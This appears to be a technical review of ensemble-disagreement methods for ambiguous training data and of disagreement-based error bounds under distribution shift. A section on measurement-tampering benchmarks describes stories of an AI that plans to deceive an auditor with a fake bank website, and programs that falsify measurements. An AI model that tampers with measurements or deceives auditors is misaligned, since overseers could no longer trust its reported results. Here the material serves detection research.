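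Even a boundary in a truly empty region may separate the values of a faint pattern. Suppose *s* clusters around +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 each, while *t* clusters around +0.01 and −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.002 each. Halfway between the clusters, the density of *s* is still 27% of its peak, while that of *t* is less than 0.001% of its peak. Density alone therefore favors a boundary between the clusters of *t*, even though they are only about 0.02 apart. The ACE loss lacks the term that Shu and colleagues add. That term would account for the narrow gap, because a shift of 0.02 reverses the prediction of a head that relies on *t* but hardly ever that of a head that relies on *s*.

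Real images carry faint traces that take a few distinct values. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) saved images at six levels of JPEG compression and with several kinds of sharpening and resizing. These changes may be subtle or imperceptible. They then trained linear classifiers, which work like heads, on the output of 47 frozen image networks. With networks trained to match images to text, such as CLIP, the classifiers could identify the compression level of ImageNet photographs more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They could also tell camera manufacturers apart better than chance with 95% of the image masked.

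A head on such a network could therefore use the compression level as its second "concept". However, Ramos and colleagues did not train heads to disagree, and a head may not use a trace just because it is available. The tank classifier of Leask and colleagues was a fine-tuned CLIP network, and their second hypothesis still followed the tanks. Ramos and colleagues found weaker traces in networks trained in other ways, and their experiments suggest that CLIP-like networks keep the traces because their pretraining rarely distorts the images.

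### How an accidental difference can grow

ACE starts from the differences ordinary training leaves between the heads. Daniels and colleagues describe this as bootstrapping the ensemble's default diversity. If the default difference is a faint pattern, ACE may amplify it.

Suppose the shared layers have already amplified *t* into a number *u* that is +1 or −1. Both heads rely mainly on *s*, but because of their random starting weights, head 1 computes the log-odds of "cow" as 2*s* + 0.1*u* and head 2 computes them as 2*s* − 0.1*u*. Both heads fit the source labels, and they initially give the same answer on every photograph. On target photographs, the product *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0) is 0.116 when *u* = +1 and 0.095 when *u* = −1, whatever the value of *s*. ACE therefore selects only photographs with *u* = +1 for (1, 0), and only photographs with *u* = −1 for (0, 1). With equal weights on the source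 and target losses, the next step raises head 1's weight on *u* and lowers head 2's. A weight of 0.1 on the faint pattern is thus enough to determine which photographs the heads learn to disagree about.

The selection also tends to favour visible concepts. When both heads give "cow" a probability of 50%, the product is 0.25, which is higher than either value above. If each head combines the animal and the ground, its prediction for a cow on sand will be uncertain, so ACE will first select cows on sand and camels on grass, the images for which the two human concepts imply different labels. Small differences between the heads then determine which head gets which answer, and these differences might follow the animal, the ground or a faint pattern.

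Related work on self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own confident answers, supports the concern. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) proves that self-training can remove a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature if the classifier starts out fairly accurate. Without such assumptions, self-training can increase that reliance by reinforcing existing biases. The theorem concerns a single classifier, so it doesn't apply directly to two heads with opposite targets.

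### Results at different rates of disagreement

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, including bird photographs, celebrity portraits and pairs of sentences. They varied the true mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured the heads' accuracy on both concepts, using the true test labels to match each head to a concept. This oracle assignment shows whether the heads learned the two concepts, but not whether someone without labels could tell which head had learned which concept.

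With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best of all the methods when the true rate was also 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose, even though the proof allows the true rate to be any amount above the bound. A loose bound may leave too many other ways to satisfy the loss, or training with it may just use too few photographs. With a bound of 0.5, ACE did best at rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below. DivDis peaked at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.

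The ACE paper also reports results on the original Waterbirds dataset, in which a few source photographs show a waterbird on land or a land bird on water. All heads trained on the bird labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent with its spread. These results also rely on oracle test data.

| Method | Worst group, bird | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
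| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| ACE 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |

The difference of 3.2 points in worst-group accuracy between ACE 0.5 and DivDis is well within the spread for DivDis. The two methods differ much more clearly in the background column. The ACE 0.5 head is right about the background 90.7% of the time, so it must mostly follow the background, which a person can see and name, or something closely correlated with it. The DivDis head is right 72.9% of the time, so the background explains less of its answers, which could reflect a mixture of bird and background, a faint pattern or plain error.

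This is good evidence that ACE can find two human concepts when the data contain two clear ones. It provides little evidence about what happens when the second concept is missing or hard to learn, which is when heads would probably use faint patterns instead.

ACE's procedure for choosing a model without target labels would not catch such a case either. It picks the version with the lowest total loss on held-out source and target data, which correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy in these experiments. Relying on a quirk of particular training photographs would raise that loss, but relying on a faint pattern that also occurs in the held-out photographs would keep it low. Daniels and colleagues also propose estimating the mix rate by raising the bound until the validation loss rises, but disagreement through faint patterns could delay the rise and make the estimate too high. They chose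 the threshold for this procedure with the help of test results and call it somewhat ad hoc.

### Detecting measurement tampering

ACE has also been useful for text, in a task where the second concept is whether an apparent success is real. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something good has happened, but an action may have falsified them. In one dataset, short Python programs add objects to a vault or remove them, and three printed values indicate whether it still contains a diamond. A program may remove the diamond but falsify one value by leaving an equally hard rock in the vault, and the other two by overwriting the functions that report them. Another dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to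 deceive the auditor, for example with a fake bank website.

The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but the untrusted ones include fake positives, where every measurement is good even though the outcome is not. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

ACE uses the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted examples as target data. One head should learn whether the outcome really occurred, and the other whether all the measurements are positive. Because a real success in these datasets involves no tampering, Daniels and colleagues kept only one direction of disagreement, in which the measurements are all positive but the outcome did not occur. They set the bound to 0.1, close to the actual share of fake positives.

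The best method on both datasets was a probe that learns from failed tampering, where the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE did much better than the simple baselines but not as well as the probe. DivDis fell between ACE and the baselines. ACE's loss uses no measurements from the untrusted examples, which would be an advantage if tampering never failed visibly. However, the benchmark starts every method from a model that can already predict the measurements, including falsified ones. Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with the original ones from Roger and colleagues, because the same probe scored only 0.95 and 0.86 there.

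The untrusted examples differ from the trusted ones in more than tampering. For instance, GPT-4 wrote all the trusted stories in a very simple style. Daniels and colleagues note that such a shift may make the heads disagree even where the outcome and the measurements match. A head that learned only the change in style would not be expected to rank real positives above fake ones, so ACE's scores suggest that its heads learned something about the tampering.

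### The proposed remedies

Daniels and colleagues count disagreement through unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. (The other is that ACE is sensitive to the choice of bound.) They suggest penalising the distance between the source and target distributions, or the distance between examples of the same class, but they test neither remedy.

Matching the two distributions would help against a marker that appears only in target photographs, because the marker makes the distributions differ. It would not remove the faint pattern *t*, which takes each of its values equally often in both sets. Only the combinations of *s* and *t* change, and penalizing new combinations would also discourage the heads from detecting a cow on sand. Shu and colleagues also point out that if the source and target data don't overlap, a flexible network can transform the target data arbitrarily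 until the distributions match.

Drawing examples of the same class together would suppress patterns that vary within a class. It would not suppress a faint pattern that matches every source label, because that pattern does not vary within a class in the source data. The target examples have no labels with which to group them by class. Neither remedy distinguishes features that people can see from features they cannot.

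### Is such disagreement informative?

A faint pattern is arguably a legitimate finding. It predicts the source labels, it yields different answers on the target photographs, and nothing in the data shows that the labels meant the animal. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong describes images of two identical digits, one above the other, with the labels 0 and 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the images. Which features matter depends on which ones vary independently in the unlabelled data. By that standard, camera noise that varies independently of the animal is as good a candidate as the ground.

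The finding can also be useful in practice, because an engineer who learns that a classifier could have relied on camera noise has a reason to check its answers when the cameras change. Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole ensemble to estimate uncertainty, which doesn't require identifying the feature behind a disagreement.

Someone who labels the disputed photographs also doesn't have to understand why the heads disagree. If one head reads the animal and the other reads faint camera noise, the person looks at a cow that the noise head calls a camel, answers "cow", and so selects the right head. The problem arises when one head reads the ground and the other reads the noise when it could have read the animal. Suppose that the animal, the ground and the noise are all independent in the target data. Each head is then right about the animal in half of the photographs where the heads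 disagree, and more labels will not produce a good classifier.

The case against faint disagreement is stronger when a person has to choose between the hypotheses themselves. In CoinRun, two pictures were enough to ask a person whether the agent should reach the coin or the wall. Two pictures chosen for their camera noise might both show a cow on grass, and the person could describe them without being able to tell which rule the labels were meant to express.

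Armstrong does not think every possible extrapolation deserves consideration. He says it takes human judgement to see only two features in the double digits. He would ignore a hypothesis under which a concept suddenly reverses, unless evidence pointed to the reversal. The grass detector that reverses when a faint marker is present is such a hypothesis, but ACE's loss cannot distinguish it from a useful one.

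Averaging the hypotheses, as one of the CoinRun agents did, avoids the question without solving the problem, because an agent that maximised the average of the coin reward and a reward for some faint pattern would put part of its effort into producing the pattern. If the second hypothesis were the exact reverse of the first, the two would cancel. Armstrong accepts that such combinations don't work for directly opposed values.

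If most image datasets contain many faint patterns, as the relabelling experiments suggest, a detector that counts each one as an ambiguity will flag nearly every dataset. Each flag may be correct, but the flags would not help an engineer find the datasets whose labels could refer to either the cow or the field.

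## Limiting the disagreement: simple critics and generated images

ACE limits disagreement to the target photographs on which the heads are already closest to disagreeing. Two other options are to restrict the disagreeing model to simple rules and to generate the images on which members have to disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) take the first option in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, to bound a classifier's error on unlabelled target data. They do not study non-robust features or ensembles that learn several concepts, so what their results imply for either is an inference. DiffDiv, which generates the images, does train ensembles.

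### Disagreement discrepancy

Suppose a classifier *h* gets 98% of source photographs right, and an engineer wants to know how badly it might do on target photographs without labels. D-BAT's worst-case argument suggests looking for a second classifier that fits the source data but disagrees with *h* on the target data as often as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg call this second classifier the critic, and train it to agree with *h* on the source data rather than with the labels. The disagreement discrepancy between *h* and any other classifier *h*′ is

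Δ(*h*, *h*′) = ε_T(*h*, *h*′) − ε_S(*h*, *h*′)

where ε_T is the share of target examples on which the two give different answers, and ε_S is the same share for source examples.

Let *y*\* be the rule that gives every example its true label. Disagreeing with *y*\* means making an error, so ε_T(*h*, *y*\*) is the target error of *h* and ε_S(*h*, *y*\*) is its source error. Rearranging the definition gives a short lemma:

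ε_T(*h*, *y*\*) = ε_S(*h*, *y*\*) + Δ(*h*, *y*\*)

The last term is unknown, because the target labels are. But nobody chose the true labels to make *h* look bad, whereas training picks the critic for exactly that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that Δ(*h*, *y*\*) is no larger than Δ(*h*, *h*′) for the trained critic *h*′. If so, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ(*h*, *h*′) + √((*n*_S + 4*n*_T) ln(1/δ) / (2*n*_S*n*_T))

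The source error and the discrepancy on the right come from held-out samples of *n*_S source and *n*_T target examples, and the square-root term accounts for sampling error.

For example, if the source error is 2% and the critic differs from *h* on 1% of source and 40% of target photographs, the discrepancy is 39 points. With 10,000 photographs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the square-root term adds 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 44.4%. With only 68 target photographs, the size of the smallest test sets in the paper, it would add about 19 points.

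### Why the critic is linear

An unrestricted critic would make the bound useless. Suppose *h* computes *s*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the marker *m* is 0 in source photographs and 1 in target photographs. A critic using the earlier rule *s*(1 − 2*m*) would match *h* on every source photograph and reverse its answer on every target photograph. The discrepancy would then be 1, and the bound would allow an error of 100%.

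A linear critic computes a weighted sum *as* + *bm* + *c* and predicts the class from its sign. To agree with *h* on the source photographs, *a* must be larger than the absolute value of *c*. In the target photographs, the marker shifts every score by the same amount. A large shift makes the critic predict "cow" every time, which disagrees with *h* on the sand photographs, but no shift can reverse the predictions on both grass and sand. If half of the target photographs show sand, the discrepancy can't exceed 0.5. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the same point with circles and squares, where a linear critic also reaches about 0.5 and older bounds allow an error of 100%.

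This protection weakens as the number of classes grows. If there are 65 equally common classes and a marker makes the critic predict the same class for every target image, the critic will disagree on 64 out of every 65 images.

The critic takes as input either the features in the last hidden layer of a network trained on the source data or that network's logits (the class scores before they are converted to probabilities), rather than pixels. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that a linear function of such features can classify well even when the data change a lot. If that is right, some linear critic probably comes close to the true rule. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, then the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated.

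However, a linear critic is only as simple as the features it receives. Linearity prevents it from combining features in elaborate ways, but if the network has already computed *sm* as a feature, the critic can use it to reverse every answer. The critic can also use a feature *u* that records a faint pattern people can't see. As with DivDis, *u* works as well as a visible feature with the same statistics. If either one matches every source label and is independent of *s* in the target data, a critic that uses it gets a discrepancy of 0.5.

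Using the logits limits the critic further. If *h* ignores *u* completely, its logits contain no information about *u*, so the critic can't use it. But if *h* also ignores the animal, the critic can't use the animal either, and an ensemble built this way would never find the second concept. Real logits probably retain some of this information. Rosenfeld and Garg expect them to keep most of what the features contain about the source and target data.

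### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite images, tissue slides and everyday objects. They trained the classifiers with several methods. Two of these, DANN and CDAN, use unlabelled target images to learn features from which another network can't tell source images from target images. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and the average gap between the two in percentage points. ATC is an earlier method that estimates the error from the classifier's confidence and doesn't aim to bound it.

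| Method | Held, other training | Gap | Held, DANN and CDAN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on logits, no allowance for chance | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

The bound from the logits was loose but nearly always held, except with DANN and CDAN. Even with those methods, it was off by an average of 5.3 points when it was too optimistic, compared with 10.0 for ATC.

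A short calculation explains the failures. In an equal mix of source and target images, guessing "source" whenever *h* and the critic agree and "target" whenever they disagree is right (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, or 75% of the time for a discrepancy of 0.5. DANN and CDAN train the features so that no such guess works well, which forces every critic's discrepancy down whether or not *h* is right about the target images.

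Daniels and colleagues propose penalising the distance between the source and target distributions. The failures suggest that this penalty might also suppress disagreement that an engineer wants to see. DANN and CDAN do something very similar, and in a quarter of cases the critic then disagreed with the classifier too little to account for the classifier's errors.

In another test, Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic only the leading principal components of the features. As they removed more components, the bound became tighter and eventually stopped holding. The manifold constraint in the collage experiment also kept only the largest variations, but it did so in pixel values, where a faint pattern is a small variation. A network may amplify a faint pattern until it is one of the largest variations in its features, so removing the smaller components wouldn't necessarily remove the pattern.

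### Losses that fall short of the largest disagreement

Counting disagreements gives no gradient, so the critic needs a smooth loss. Rosenfeld and Garg use the ordinary prediction loss on source data, with the answers of *h* as labels, and add for each target image

ln(1 + exp(*z* − average of the other logits))

where *z* is the critic's logit for the class that *h* predicts. They report that this loss led to larger discrepancies than D-BAT's.

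Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic. If an image is *r* times as likely in the source data as in the target data, the critic maximises the discrepancy by disagreeing with *h* when *r* is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. With *K* classes, however, the critic that minimises their loss starts to agree once *r* exceeds *K*/(2*K* − 2), which is 0.56 for ten classes. With an older loss, designed for detecting harmful changes in data, it starts to agree at 1/(*K* − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes.

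For example, at *r* = 0.7, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss assigns a probability of 14% to the class that *h* predicts and 9.5% to each of the other nine, so it agrees with *h* when it should disagree.

Marchant and colleagues replace the loss on target images with −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the critic's probability for the class that *h* predicts. D-BAT's loss reduces to the same expression when the first model is certain of its answer. Their proof that minimising the new loss always leads to the largest discrepancy appears to work only for two classes. At *r* = 0.7, the loss is lowest when *p* is 41%, however the critic divides the other 59%. The critic disagrees with *h* if it gives all 59% to one class, but still agrees if it spreads the 59% evenly over nine classes. The proof relies on the critic's top class having more than half of the probability, which need not be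 true with ten classes. So the new loss allows the right answer where the older ones exclude it, but doesn't guarantee it.

The new loss works better in practice. Across 130 combinations of dataset and model, it found the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time. For classifiers trained with DANN and CDAN, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. These results seem to conflict with the poor results that Rosenfeld and Garg report for D-BAT's loss. The difference may arise because Marchant and colleagues compute the new loss in a more numerically stable way.

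### An attack on the bound

Marchant and colleagues also tested the bound on target images that they had altered to defeat it. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, pushing *h* towards wrong answers while keeping the critic in agreement with *h*. Over 20 steps, the attack alternated between adjusting the images and retraining the critic.

The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three in 87.5% of cases without an attack, and in every case when the attack altered half of the target images. But the bound failed more often as the share of altered images grew. With CIFAR-10 as the source and CIFAR-10.1 as the target, altering half of the target images raised the true error from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the bound stayed at about 28.5%. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once, so they warn against comparing individual datasets, but they found the same trend across the datasets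 as a whole.

Some of the bounds that held were uninformative. Even without an attack, the new loss gave a bound of 100% for every target in CIFAR-100 and Office-Home, which have 100 and 65 classes.

The attack probably works because the critic's only input is the logits of *h*. If a faint change gives a cat image the logits of a typical dog, nothing in that input indicates a cat. The critic therefore inherits the non-robust features that *h* relies on. This makes it agree too much, whereas the worry about ensembles is that members disagree too easily. Both problems can arise because a linear function of fragile features is itself fragile. The experiment does not show which features a critic uses on unaltered photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about whether ensemble members use faint patterns to disagree.

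### Can a linear critic use faint patterns?

Ramos and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used linear classifiers to detect compression levels from the features of frozen networks, and a linear critic on those features could do the same. But the traces of compression were clearest in networks such as CLIP, and neither Rosenfeld and Garg nor Marchant and colleagues used such networks.

In the CIFAR-10 example, the critic's discrepancy on unaltered images was only 0.17, even with the new loss. If source-trained features always contained enough faint patterns to support any answer on the target data, a critic would reach a discrepancy near 1 every time. The linear restriction therefore limits how much a critic can disagree on some datasets, but we can't tell from this whether the remaining disagreement comes from patterns people can see.

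Features from adversarial training would probably contain fewer faint patterns but also reduce accuracy, as in the comparisons with DVERGE. Neither paper on disagreement discrepancy tests them.

### Images from a partly trained generator

DiffDiv changes the images on which the ensemble members disagree and leaves the members themselves unrestricted. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) point out that methods such as DivDis and D-BAT need unlabelled images in which the concepts do not always occur together, and that these can be expensive to collect. They generate the images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

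The diffusion model trains only on images in which all the features match the label. But at certain stages of training, it also generates new combinations of features, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the training set.

Scimeca and colleagues counted the new combinations using pictures of simple coloured shapes and a nearly perfect classifier trained on every combination. Early in training, the diffusion model produced many new combinations, but the images did not resemble the data well. In a middle stage, which they call originative, it produced fewer new combinations but the images looked more like real ones. Later, the model reproduced the training data almost exactly and new combinations became rare. The best time to stop training is therefore before the model is as accurate as it could be.

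They tested the method on three datasets:

| Dataset | Features that match the label | Training images | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites (shapes) | colour, orientation, scale, shape | 34,998 | 100 |
| UTKFace (faces) | ethnicity, gender, age | 1,634 | 800 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | pale skin, oval face | 2,914 | 1,200 |

For each dataset, they trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks to fit the labels of the real images and disagree on 3,000 generated ones. They compared five diversity objectives. One, adapted from DivDis, lowers the mutual information between members' predictions. Two raise the cross-entropy or the KL divergence between members' predictions. The last two raise each member's distance from the ensemble's average prediction, one using absolute differences and the other squared differences. For comparison, they also trained ensembles to disagree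 on real images in which the features were not correlated.

### What the members learned

Scimeca and colleagues tested each member on real images in which only one feature matched the label, to find out which feature it had learned. They assigned each member to the feature on which it was most accurate. Without a diversity objective, all 100 members followed colour in the shapes, ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA. The table shows the percentage of members assigned to any other feature after training to disagree on real or generated images.

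| Objective | Shapes, real | Shapes, generated | UTKFace, real | UTKFace, generated | CelebA, real | CelebA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 4 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 9 | 11 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Absolute distance | 9 | 11 | 38 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Squared distance | 16 | 7 | 37 | 17 | 12 | 9 |

By this measure, generated images worked about as well as real ones for the shapes and clearly worse for UTKFace. Scimeca and colleagues instead emphasise the diversity of the members' predictions, which with generated images was almost always within 5% of the level reached with real ones. But between 77% and 100% of members trained on generated images still followed the original feature. Predictions can evidently become much more diverse without many members switching to another known feature.

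Some of the apparent switches may not be real. A member that scores 52% on oval faces and 51% on pale skin counts as following face shape, although it has learned hardly anything about either feature. This is a particular concern for CelebA, where average accuracy on ordinary validation images fell from 85.7% to 65.9% with the absolute-distance objective and generated images (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy on the features that the ordinary ensembles had ignored rose on all three datasets with all five objectives, but only by an average of 0.5 to 8.2 points.

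The experiments also relied on some of the data that the method is meant to replace. Scimeca and colleagues chose the weight of each diversity objective by training and testing on real images with uncorrelated features. An engineer who has only the correlated training set would need another way to choose these weights.

### Artefacts in generated images

Real target photographs prevent members from differing off the manifold, but generated images can make this possible again. In the earlier example with two pixels, *a* and *b*, natural pictures always have *b* = 0. Suppose *a* is +1 or −1 and the generator always leaves a faint trace of *b* = 0.01. One member computes *a* + 200*b* and another *a* − 200*b*. On natural pictures, both compute *a*, so they agree. On generated pictures, they compute *a* + 2, which is always positive, and *a* − 2, which is always negative. They disagree about every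 generated picture without having learned a second concept.

Generated images could plausibly carry such traces, since deepfake detectors work by finding differences between real and generated images, and DiffDiv deliberately uses generators that have not finished training. Scimeca and colleagues say the generated images should lie on the data manifold, but they do not test whether the images carry faint artefacts or whether ensemble members use those artefacts.

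Some of their results suggest that artefacts are not the whole explanation. The percentages in the table come from real images, which have no generator artefacts, yet some members still changed on them. The generator's stage of training also mattered. On the shapes, with the mutual-information objective, images from the least trained generators led to little diversity, although they were the least natural. Diversity rose with further training, then fell as the generator approached an exact copy of the data. If any unnatural trace were enough to make members disagree, the earliest images should have worked best.

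Other results are compatible with members disagreeing about artefacts in the generated images. Two members that follow ethnicity in real photographs but respond differently to an artefact would both appear in the table as following ethnicity, as most members of these ensembles do. However, members that disagreed on real images also mostly followed the original feature, so artefacts aren't needed to explain this pattern.

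A generator may also reproduce faint patterns from its training photographs. If it can put a familiar shape in a new colour, it might also combine a cow with the camera noise that was in every camel photograph. Members could then disagree by using the noise, as they could on real target photographs. If the generator smooths the noise away, they cannot use it. The experiments do not show which happens.

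Scimeca and colleagues suggest stopping the generator's training at the stage where the ensemble's diversity rises most and its accuracy falls least. This criterion may not help, because members that use an artefact absent from real images lose no accuracy on real ones, and so look ideal if an engineer measures diversity on generated images.

ColorDSprites would allow a direct test because the full dataset contains every combination of features. Researchers could match each generated picture to a real one with the same colour, shape, scale and orientation, then compare how often two members disagree on the generated pictures and on the real ones. Similar rates would suggest that the members respond to what the pictures show. If the members disagreed mainly on the generated pictures, the cause would have to be something the generator had added or left out.
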